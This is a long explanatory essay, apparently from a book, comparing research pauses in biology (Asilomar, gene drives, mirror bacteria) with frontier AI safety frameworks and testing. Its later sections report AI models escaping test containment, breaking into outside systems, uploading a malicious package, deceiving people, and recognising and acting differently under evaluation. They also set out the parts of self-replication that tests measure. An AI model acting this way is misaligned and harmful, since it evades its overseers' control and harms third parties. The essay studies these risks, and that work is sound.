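The company would gain 100 or lose 10,000, so its break-even risk is about 1%. Bostrom's average person would gain 1,360 years or lose 40, so the break-even risk is 97%. His result therefore depends almost entirely on what he counts as the gain and the loss.

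The gain depends on superintelligence nearly abolishing death from disease and ageing. If it added only 20 years to each life, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting future years at 3% raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

The loss is small because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He says so, and notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be best if future generations count as well. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, looks at the survival of humanity instead. In a model like that, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety research removes more risk than the year adds from other dangers, such as nuclear war. If those other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best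 delay is about 29 years rather than eight months, and the risk from AI at launch is a little under 1%.

Even people who care only about those now living might reject the gamble. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young have more to lose, and nobody has asked either group for consent. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does not say that his models support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as by moving the work into military programmes or becoming permanent.

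In his more detailed models, the better strategy is to reach the ability to build superintelligence quickly and then pause, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest during this pause, because researchers can examine the actual system. In one version they also test the system repeatedly, launching early if it passes and waiting if it fails, as the company does in the worked example. Most of the study therefore happens between building the first working system and releasing it, which is too late if the system can do irreparable damage during training or internal use.

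## Biologists who stopped to study self-replicating organisms

Bostrom would pause after the first working system. Biologists have had to decide at least three times how early to stop work on organisms that copy themselves. In the 1970s they paused some work on recombinant DNA soon after it began. In 2014 the designers of a new kind of gene drive published their idea before building one. Since 2024 a group has opposed making mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many of these people had built their careers on this research and wanted most of it to continue.

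### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Bacteria could carry this recombinant DNA and copy it whenever they divided. *Another Asilomar?*, in The Scientist, recounts fears that a common laboratory bacterium with the wrong genes might spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking researchers to put off certain experiments. The committee couldn't enforce the request, but most researchers complied.

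The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the participants wanted most of the work to go ahead under safeguards. They said caution was needed because nobody knew how dangerous the new organisms were.

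Berg and colleagues' main rule was that containment should match the estimated risk, and they described four levels of it. At the lowest, researchers needed little more than the habits of a hospital laboratory, such as not eating or smoking at the bench. At the highest, they had to work behind airlocks and shower before leaving. For the riskier experiments, they also had to use bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory, and to test these weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them. The Foresight guidelines later proposed a similar safeguard for machines, which would depend on artificial vitamins.

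The participants agreed to defer a few experiments, including work with genes from the most dangerous pathogens, because they thought these were too dangerous for any containment then available. They expected to be strict at first and to revise the rules as they learned more. They also listed what they needed to find out. Little was known, for example, about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab. Molecular biologists rarely did such experiments, so they would need help from ecologists and specialists in infection. Berg and colleagues wanted answers before anyone used the technique on a large scale.

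In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, issued rules based on this scheme. Studies of the feared hazards found little to worry about, and NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon turned against the restrictions. Zadeh writes in *The Doomsday Organism* that Watson said he would rather eat the bacteria than be licked by a neighbour's dog, and complained that colleagues were deferring research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers".

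Watson was right about the danger, but the pause could still have been a good decision. Nobody had the evidence in 1974, and seven months was a short delay for a chance to look for it. The rules slowed some research for years, and the delays would have been worse if Berg and his colleagues had not planned from the start to revise them.

### What Asilomar left out

The conference dealt with biohazards, meaning harm to laboratory workers, the public, animals and plants. The organisers left out most of the social and ethical questions, such as whether people should alter human genes, who would own the new organisms, and whether armies would use them. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian of science Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". He says that technical discussions dominated and that there were no talks about who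 would be affected. He adds that the participants didn't start on guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability.

Critics object that a small group of scientists decided for everyone else which consequences counted. Other people soon wanted a say, and in the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at its universities while a board of local residents, most of them not scientists, reviewed them. After several months the board let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. Questions about who owns altered organisms and who may release them came up again with genetically modified crops, and by then companies had made large investments that depended on the answers.

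The organisers had only a few days, and a meeting on every consequence of genetic engineering might have ended without agreement. But the residents of Cambridge examined the research without rejecting it, so scientists may have feared a wider discussion more than they needed to.

### Gene drives

An ordinary gene has a 50% chance of passing from a parent to each offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

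Suppose that a share u of the gene copies in a population lack the drive. If the animals mate at random, a fraction u² of the next generation inherits two ordinary copies, and only those animals can pass on an ordinary copy. The share without the drive therefore falls from u to u² in one generation, and after n generations it is

u^(2^n).

If the drive starts in 1% of the copies, u is 0.99. After eight generations only about 8% of copies lack the drive, and after ten almost none do. An ordinary gene that made no difference to survival would still be at about 1%. Real drives spread less perfectly, because they may harm their carriers and some animals are resistant, but a small release could still change a whole species.

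Austin Burt had proposed one way to make such drives in 2003, but technical difficulties kept them largely theoretical. Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues (2014), in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, explained how CRISPR, a new gene-editing tool, could make them practical. They hoped drives would help prevent diseases and control invasive species, but they warned of unwanted ecological effects and thought a drive would almost certainly cross national borders. They proposed ways to limit a drive's spread or reverse its effects, and asked for public discussion while the technology was still theoretical.

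The public had less than a year's notice before two biologists in California, working independently, reported a CRISPR drive in laboratory fruit flies. Researchers from several of the groups involved then published joint recommendations for containing such experiments. In 2016 the US National Academies advised that no drive was ready for release but that research should continue. In 2018 the countries in the UN biodiversity convention called for a separate risk assessment of each proposed release, and for consent from the communities it might affect. A decade after the 2014 paper, nobody had released a gene drive into the wild.

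Esvelt also said in 2017 that he had made a mistake in suggesting self-spreading drives for conservation, after mathematical models indicated that even a small release would probably spread widely. His group now works on drives that stay in one area. Three of the 2014 paper's four authors had filed for patents, so they stood to gain from the technology, but Ornes reports that Esvelt argued against using it for profit until there were proper safeguards and it had been shown to work against malaria.

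Publishing early let critics and regulators start work before there was anything to release, but it also showed every competent laboratory what to try. Bill Joy argued for relinquishment partly because of this second effect. The risk was probably worth taking with gene drives, because the fruit fly experiment suggests that others would soon have found the method anyway, and a drive in a sexually reproducing animal spreads only as fast as the animal breeds. Neither reason applies to every self-replicating organism.

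### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse too many molecules at once, but people might eventually build one.

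In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the synthetic biologist John Glass told Ornes. The foundation awarded about $4 million for the work. Chemists had pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would resist attack by normal life, but nobody at the meeting was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease.

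Esvelt began looking into the danger at about the same time, with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted other specialists, hoping for the same. By late 2023 a growing group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was unconcerned at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he considered the earlier steps, in which immune cells have to detect an invader. The receptors they use are themselves left- or right-handed, so he concluded that the body might never start to respond.

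In December 2024, 38 scientists published their conclusions as Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, with a technical report of 299 pages. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror bacteria, and most had initially doubted that the risk was serious. They gave these reasons for not making them:

- Mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might cause lethal infections in a wide range of species.
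- Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might not be able to consume them.
- They could find enough food outside the laboratory, because some common nutrients are the same in both forms.
- Nobody could deploy mirror antibiotics or other defences throughout the world's ecosystems.
- The benefits are limited, because there are other ways to make mirror molecules for medicine.

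Adamala and colleagues also rejected the main safeguard from Asilomar. Researchers could make a mirror bacterium that depended on an artificial nutrient, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and somebody else could remove it or use the same method to make bacteria without it. So they recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even contained ones, unless "compelling evidence" emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

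This is a conditional halt on one kind of organism, judged by the tests for telling study from rejection. The scientists want research on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells to continue. They also suggest studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and developing ways to detect mirror bacteria, neither of which requires building the bacteria. Kate Adamala and John Glass, two of the authors, specialise in synthetic cells and gave up one goal of their own field. That is some evidence of their sincerity, though it doesn't show that they are right.

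### Two years of meetings

Participants at a February 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". By April, according to Zadeh, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it. Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris in June. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reports that many of them felt self-regulation was not enough. It also reports Adamala's view that virtually everyone who had wanted to develop mirror cells had agreed not to.

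Funders and international bodies responded faster than legislators. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that several American funders had ruled out funding work aimed at mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But as of February 2026 the major scientific bodies had not adopted a moratorium even on research aimed directly at creating mirror life. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland he was disappointed because he thought this was a simple request. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, called for a global forum to define "red lines" well before mirror life became feasible.

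*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November 2026, estimated that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years. This is not strong independent confirmation of the 2024 technical report, which gave the same range, because Matthew Nicotra, who co-wrote the RAND guide, also signed the 2024 warning. The same month, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect such organisms. Detection could help with a small, early leak, but Adamala and colleagues don't expect any countermeasure to stop mirror bacteria once they have spread widely.

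### Do the critics have a point?

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, ranks mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He argues that mirror bacteria would find less to eat than their natural competitors and fare badly. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 authors, accepts that they would grow slowly but thinks the lack of predators would make up for it.

Ellington and Oehm could both be right about the part they emphasise, since Ellington's argument is about the birth rate and Oehm's is mostly about the death rate. A population grows whenever its birth rate is higher than its death rate. Ordinary bacteria in a stable pond may divide quickly, but their numbers stay level because other organisms kill them just as quickly. Mirror bacteria that divided at a fifth of that rate would still multiply if they died at a tenth of it. Nobody has measured either rate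 for mirror bacteria, because they don't exist.

Researchers can still learn something about the death rate. Fady's organisation has drawn up a list of experiments that would not bring mirror life closer, including tests of whether immune systems recognise mirror molecules. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. The evidence on immunity is less certain. Some scientists point out that glycans, sugar chains on the surface of cells, already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems recognise both. Researchers will find it harder to learn what would happen in soil or the sea, which no experiment on molecules alone could settle.

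The condition for lifting the halt may therefore be very hard to meet. Esvelt seems to accept this, since he thinks the work should stop "perhaps indefinitely", in Ornes's words. That position is close to relinquishment, but it is easier to defend for mirror bacteria than for most technologies. If people can get nearly all the benefits in other ways, they would gain almost nothing by building mirror bacteria, so almost no risk would be worth taking.

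Other critics object to the attention the subject receives. Alexander Titus, a member of an American commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that a "doomsday scenario" distracts people from real biological threats. Nordmann makes the same complaint about speculative ethics. In Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026), one expert answers "Not at all", because nobody has come close to making it. That is a good reason not to panic, but it also means researchers would give up little by stopping now, so it is a poor reason to wait. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supports the organisation that convenes many of these meetings, and critics say the charity's concern for the distant future leads it to give too much weight to unlikely catastrophes. Its funding could influence which questions researchers study, but it doesn't affect whether an immune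 system would recognise a mirror protein.

### Which earlier steps to restrict

Most of the practical disagreement is about research that stops short of creating a living cell. Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and would consider monitoring purchases of some mirror components. They propose no new restrictions on most other mirror chemistry.

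The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror one could make mirror proteins for use as drugs. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks going from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Glass told Zadeh that a mirror ribosome would shorten the estimate of 10 to 30 years.

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, has worked towards a mirror ribosome for a decade. He argues that it could make useful medicines more efficiently than chemistry can, and that it would still be far from a living organism. He has an obvious interest in continuing, but the restriction would mean giving up a real medical benefit. Fady thinks people shouldn't make mirror ribosomes, though he could accept their use outside cells if nobody ever put one into a cell. Somebody would have to enforce that condition in every laboratory that had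 one.

Experts discussed the same question at a workshop in Washington in September 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists points made by individual participants but does not endorse them. One participant thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. Another wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence. Ellington said that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, even though he doubts the danger.

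### How the three cases compare

| | Recombinant DNA | Gene drives | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage at the time | First experiments done | Design published before the authors built one | An idea, with some components made |
| Possible builders | Many laboratories, soon including inexperienced ones | Laboratories with gene-editing skills | Nobody yet |
| Cost of waiting | Months of research, with longer delays for some experiments | Possibly many deaths from malaria | Small for the cell, larger for the mirror ribosome |
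| Social effects | Mostly left out | The authors asked for public debate | Ethicists and policymakers involved early |
| Outcome | A pause, then rules that NIH relaxed | Laboratory work continued, with no wild release in the first ten years | Funders withdrew, with no general moratorium by early 2026 |

A voluntary halt can last longer when fewer groups are able to build the thing being halted. An 80,000 Hours interview with the head of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund gives a rough cost of $500 million to $1 billion for making mirror life from today's starting point. Few groups could spend that without anyone noticing. Recombinant DNA research was so much cheaper that a pause of several years would probably have broken down.

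Waiting does the most harm with gene drives. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if a drive could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, about 60,000 more people would die for each year of delay. That is a strong reason to finish the research quickly, though no one has yet shown that a drive would work in the wild.

Social questions received more attention in the later cases. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes one workshop on mirror life, held in 2025 and attended by more than 125 people, that concentrated on how governance, safety and public dialogue could develop along with the science. The wider public has been harder to reach. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry after the 2024 warning and was shocked when hardly anyone noticed.

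These cases are a biased sample, because people remember the occasions when researchers stopped. Compliance can also be hard to check. In 2017, NIH ended a three-year ban on funding some experiments with dangerous viruses, and several papers appeared almost immediately. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security, told Zadeh that work seemed to have continued in the background.

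### What carries over to AI

Like gene drives and mirror bacteria, advanced AI has effects that cross borders, and its release can be impossible to reverse. The most capable models are also expensive to build, as a mirror bacterium would be, so only a few organisations would have to agree to a halt.

But those organisations have much stronger reasons to continue. Hardly anyone's income depends on mirror bacteria, while AI companies already sell their models and compete to release better ones. Lentzos calls research funders and academic publishers "the real levers" for stopping work on mirror life, because scientists need both. An AI company can fund research from its sales and investments, and doesn't have to publish anything.

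Biologists can also start by studying mirror molecules, which are safer because they can't reproduce, to learn whether an immune system recognises them. Small AI models are a less reliable guide to large ones, because new abilities can appear in training. No one has found a component of an AI model that would serve as a warning, as a mirror ribosome might. The limits on training computation proposed by Scher and colleagues are a substitute, but computation measures how much work goes into a model, not what it can do.

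Developers could more easily borrow Asilomar's rule of matching containment to estimated risk and revising both. They would also have to study social effects. Their containment would need to be better than the biologists', because an AI model that is good at finding flaws in software might look for flaws in its containment, which bacteria don't do.

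## What AI developers examine before they build

Several AI models broke out of containment in 2026 while their developers were still testing them. Developers study a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) at every stage from planning to release, but they have promised to study it most thoroughly just before release, when it already exists.

### Predicting a model before training it

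Before a large training run, developers mostly try to find out whether the run will be worth the money. They train much smaller models by the same method, measure how well each one predicts text, and extrapolate. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described fitting a curve of the form

L = aC^b + c,

where C is the computation used in training, L is the loss (a measure of the model's errors in prediction), and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. None of the small models used more than about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, yet the curve predicted its final loss accurately.

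A developer can't tell from the curve what the model will be able to do. When two models differ slightly in loss, only the better one may be able to plan a break-in to a computer network. Anthropic tried to allow for this in its first safety policy, from 2023, which called for tests with enough margin for a sixfold increase in computation before a model became dangerous. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, because it could not predict the margin confidently with its techniques. Some tests also left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, though Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have hidden much. It dropped the fixed margin in October 2024.

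### What the frameworks require

The large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's original commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

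Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. The company now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations if others don't. It promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automated AI research seems to have doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead in building such a model and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors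 with such models can make that argument and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. When the company releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must also publish an analysis of the new model's risks. If it uses a model only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Its staff can therefore use the model for weeks before outsiders read about those risks. The policy doesn't name any assessment that Anthropic must finish before it starts training.

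Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a designated officer to approve decisions to develop or release models, and each risk report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. But outside the two situations involving competitors, the policy lists no finding that would require the officer to refuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the policy sets no condition that must be met before release: "You can just release things." This is slightly too harsh, given the approval and reporting requirements.

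OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for developing and releasing AI models. OpenAI will not release a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The condition on development is hard to apply because OpenAI has to notice that a model is becoming Critical while still training it.

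In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for attacking computer systems. The company paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned run would wait while it trained and evaluated at a smaller scale. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

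Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and it published the recommendations as initial guidelines while it worked on a framework. If OpenAI adopts them as a rule, part of its required study will come before part of its training.

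The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also starts from tests of an existing model. It defines levels of dangerous capability and requires a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of them. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends the review to large-scale internal use.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, which may be before training starts, since the company chooses how much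 computation to use. Under the code, companies are also expected to run short tests during training, at points fixed in advance, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No required assessment | No required assessment | No required assessment | A safety framework, and notice to the Commission once the company knows the model will pass the threshold |
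| During training | A promise to delay in two situations involving competitors | Safeguards if a capability becomes Critical | Repeated tests meant to give early warning | Short tests at points fixed in advance |
| Internal use | A published analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risks | Safeguards if a capability is Critical | Safety review of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Continuing assessment |
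| Release | A published analysis of any significantly more capable model | Safeguards for High and Critical capabilities | Safety review of models that reach a dangerous level | Full assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office |

Under the code, a company should stop developing a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the company proposes the standard for what is acceptable. The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exclusion covers tests in which models have escaped. The code's requirements for the training stage may therefore be the hardest for the Commission to enforce.

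Companies often do more than these documents require. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company keeps models in closed environments during research and tests their alignment (whether they behave as intended) before and during internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties, says that the company's practices sometimes go beyond the law. But a company can abandon a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic's change of policy showed that this is true of written promises too.

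### Testing for self-replication

The AI Act's introductory text lists models "making copies of themselves" as a risk. Testers can't let a model try to spread across the internet to see whether it can, so they break the ability into parts and test each part in a closed environment, much as the NASA team in 1980 listed the abilities a machine would need to defeat its off switch.

RepliBench, published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025 (Black, Stickland and colleagues), is the best-known test of this kind. It divides self-replication into four abilities:

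- obtaining money and computing power
- copying the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, out of the place where they are kept
- setting up a working copy on other computers
- keeping that copy running for a long time

The institute wrote 20 families of tasks covering these abilities, many with easier and harder versions, and gave them to five leading models. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 on the hardest versions. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread by themselves in a test network, but they did badly at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat, but they were improving quickly.

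Those scores allowed a model ten attempts at each task. If its chance of success in one attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10.

The chance of at least one success in ten attempts passes 50% when the chance of success on each attempt is only about 7%. Allowing ten attempts is sensible for a program that can run many times at little cost, but a reader who took 50% as the chance of success on each attempt would greatly overestimate the model.

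A model that can do each part may still fail to do them all in sequence. Suppose it has a 60% chance of succeeding at each of the four abilities. It then completes the sequence only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the time. If it can retry each step once, its chance of success rises to 84% per step and about 50% for the sequence. Testers therefore learn little about the whole from testing the parts unless they also know how many retries a model would get. In the real world, a failed attempt might also alert someone, which a closed test may not capture.

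By December 2025, the institute had reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that two leading models had success rates above 60% on its self-replication tests. It still thought an attempt was unlikely to work in real conditions, and it had seen no model try spontaneously. A year later, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result doesn't show that either model could replicate itself, but the ability to break into well-protected computers would be useful to a self-copying program.

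These tests have had little direct effect on the rules. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, before RepliBench existed, Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. Anthropic's current table of thresholds, which covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, has no separate entry for self-replication. The company says it wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thinks replication at the level first considered needs the stronger safeguards. A developer ought to be able to revise a threshold as it learns more, but the policy's list of changes doesn't include the evidence for the new judgement, so an outsider can't tell whether the danger turned out to be smaller or the original rule was becoming inconvenient.

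### When a model knows it is being tested

Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that a Claude model it examined in 2026 remarked on being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of how it would behave otherwise. A model that behaves well in such a test may have good aims, or it may only have recognised the test.

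Developers combine different methods to examine AI systems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known problems, monitoring of behaviour during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. It says that each method has gaps. The combined evidence is most useful when the methods miss different problems.

Judging how capable a model is can also be difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. It decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage by such models without waiting for one to cross the threshold clearly. This is a good way to handle an uncertain threshold, because it is safer to waste some effort studying a model below it than to leave one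 above it unstudied.

### What testing caught and missed in 2026

The clearest success of pre-release testing in 2026 was OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring out in October. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the model after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The tests evidently influenced the release decision even though OpenAI had something to lose by waiting, but they came too late to affect the decision to train the model. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

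Release tests couldn't have prevented that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing the models' hacking ability internally, with some safeguards reduced to show the full risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, compromised parts of its systems and of OpenAI's research systems.

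OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If developers monitor only the models they believe to be dangerous, they will miss the ones they have underestimated, which most need monitoring. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at or above the level of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The new system examines the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing needed, or roughly $20 million on a run that uses $100 million of computing. That is a lot to pay for information, but a developer can budget for it, and the system shortens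 the delay that worried Wiener.

Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July and September. In each, testers told a Claude model that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and the model broke into real outside systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour in these four cases.

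These models behaved badly because they believed they were being tested, whereas testers usually worry that a model will behave well because it suspects a test. Their testers had told them it was a test, which partly excuses them, but a careful person who was told that a building was empty would still stop on hearing voices inside. If the tests had stayed offline as planned, the models might not have met real evidence against their belief, and Anthropic might not have discovered that they would recklessly discount it. Anthropic made this important discovery by accident, and people who had not agreed to take part bore the consequences.

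The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four incidents all happened during tests. The developers had treated testing as a step that came before a model could affect the world, but a test of hacking ability gives the model a goal and tools and often removes some of its restraints. Developers therefore need to examine the test environment before they examine the model, and at least as carefully. Checking the internet connection in these tests, for example, would not have required any knowledge of AI.

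Outside reviewers may notice assumptions that developers take for granted. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work on site to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic promises a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, though a trust that helps oversee the company can also request one.

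### Asking researchers to predict social effects

Nearly all these tests concern what a model itself may do. The largest attempt to make AI researchers think about social consequences began in 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Authors had to discuss the ethical aspects of their work and its possible good and bad effects on society, though those with purely theoretical work could say the question did not apply.

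*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), by Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, examines 300 of the statements. Researchers wrote about privacy, work, the media and the environment, but also about technical qualities such as efficiency, which have social consequences only when somebody uses the technology. Some described a specific harm to a specific group, while others made remarks general enough to fit almost any paper. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all the statements from the accepted papers. They concluded that a requirement to write such statements needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion.

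Researchers were poorly placed to write the impact statements that NeurIPS required. Most were not social scientists, they wrote the statements after finishing the work, and they had little to gain from describing a serious harm. A mathematician who improves a method for training networks also has no good way to know whether a hospital or an army will use it. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed possible negative effects.

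The experiment still had some value because it made thousands of people consider a question that many had never had to answer in print, and it gave other researchers a record of their answers. But they considered the consequences just before publication, about two stages too late to change what anyone built.

### Planning for lost jobs

Anthropic has done more than most developers to discuss what its products may do to employment. Its chief executive, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that there is a decent possibility that AI will cause significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts. He proposes different measures for different degrees of harm:

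| If job losses are | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| Still uncertain | Better government statistics on how AI affects employment |
| Appearing, but possible to slow | Insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, tax incentives to keep staff, and grants for training |
| Large and permanent | Long-term income support, such as a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on the companies concerned or on capital gains |

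This plan prepares for several futures, as the critics of job-exposure scores recommend. Governments could start collecting the statistics now without knowing which of the other two cases will follow. But the plan doesn't specify the level of unemployment at which governments should move from one response to the next, and nothing in it would change the model that causes the losses.

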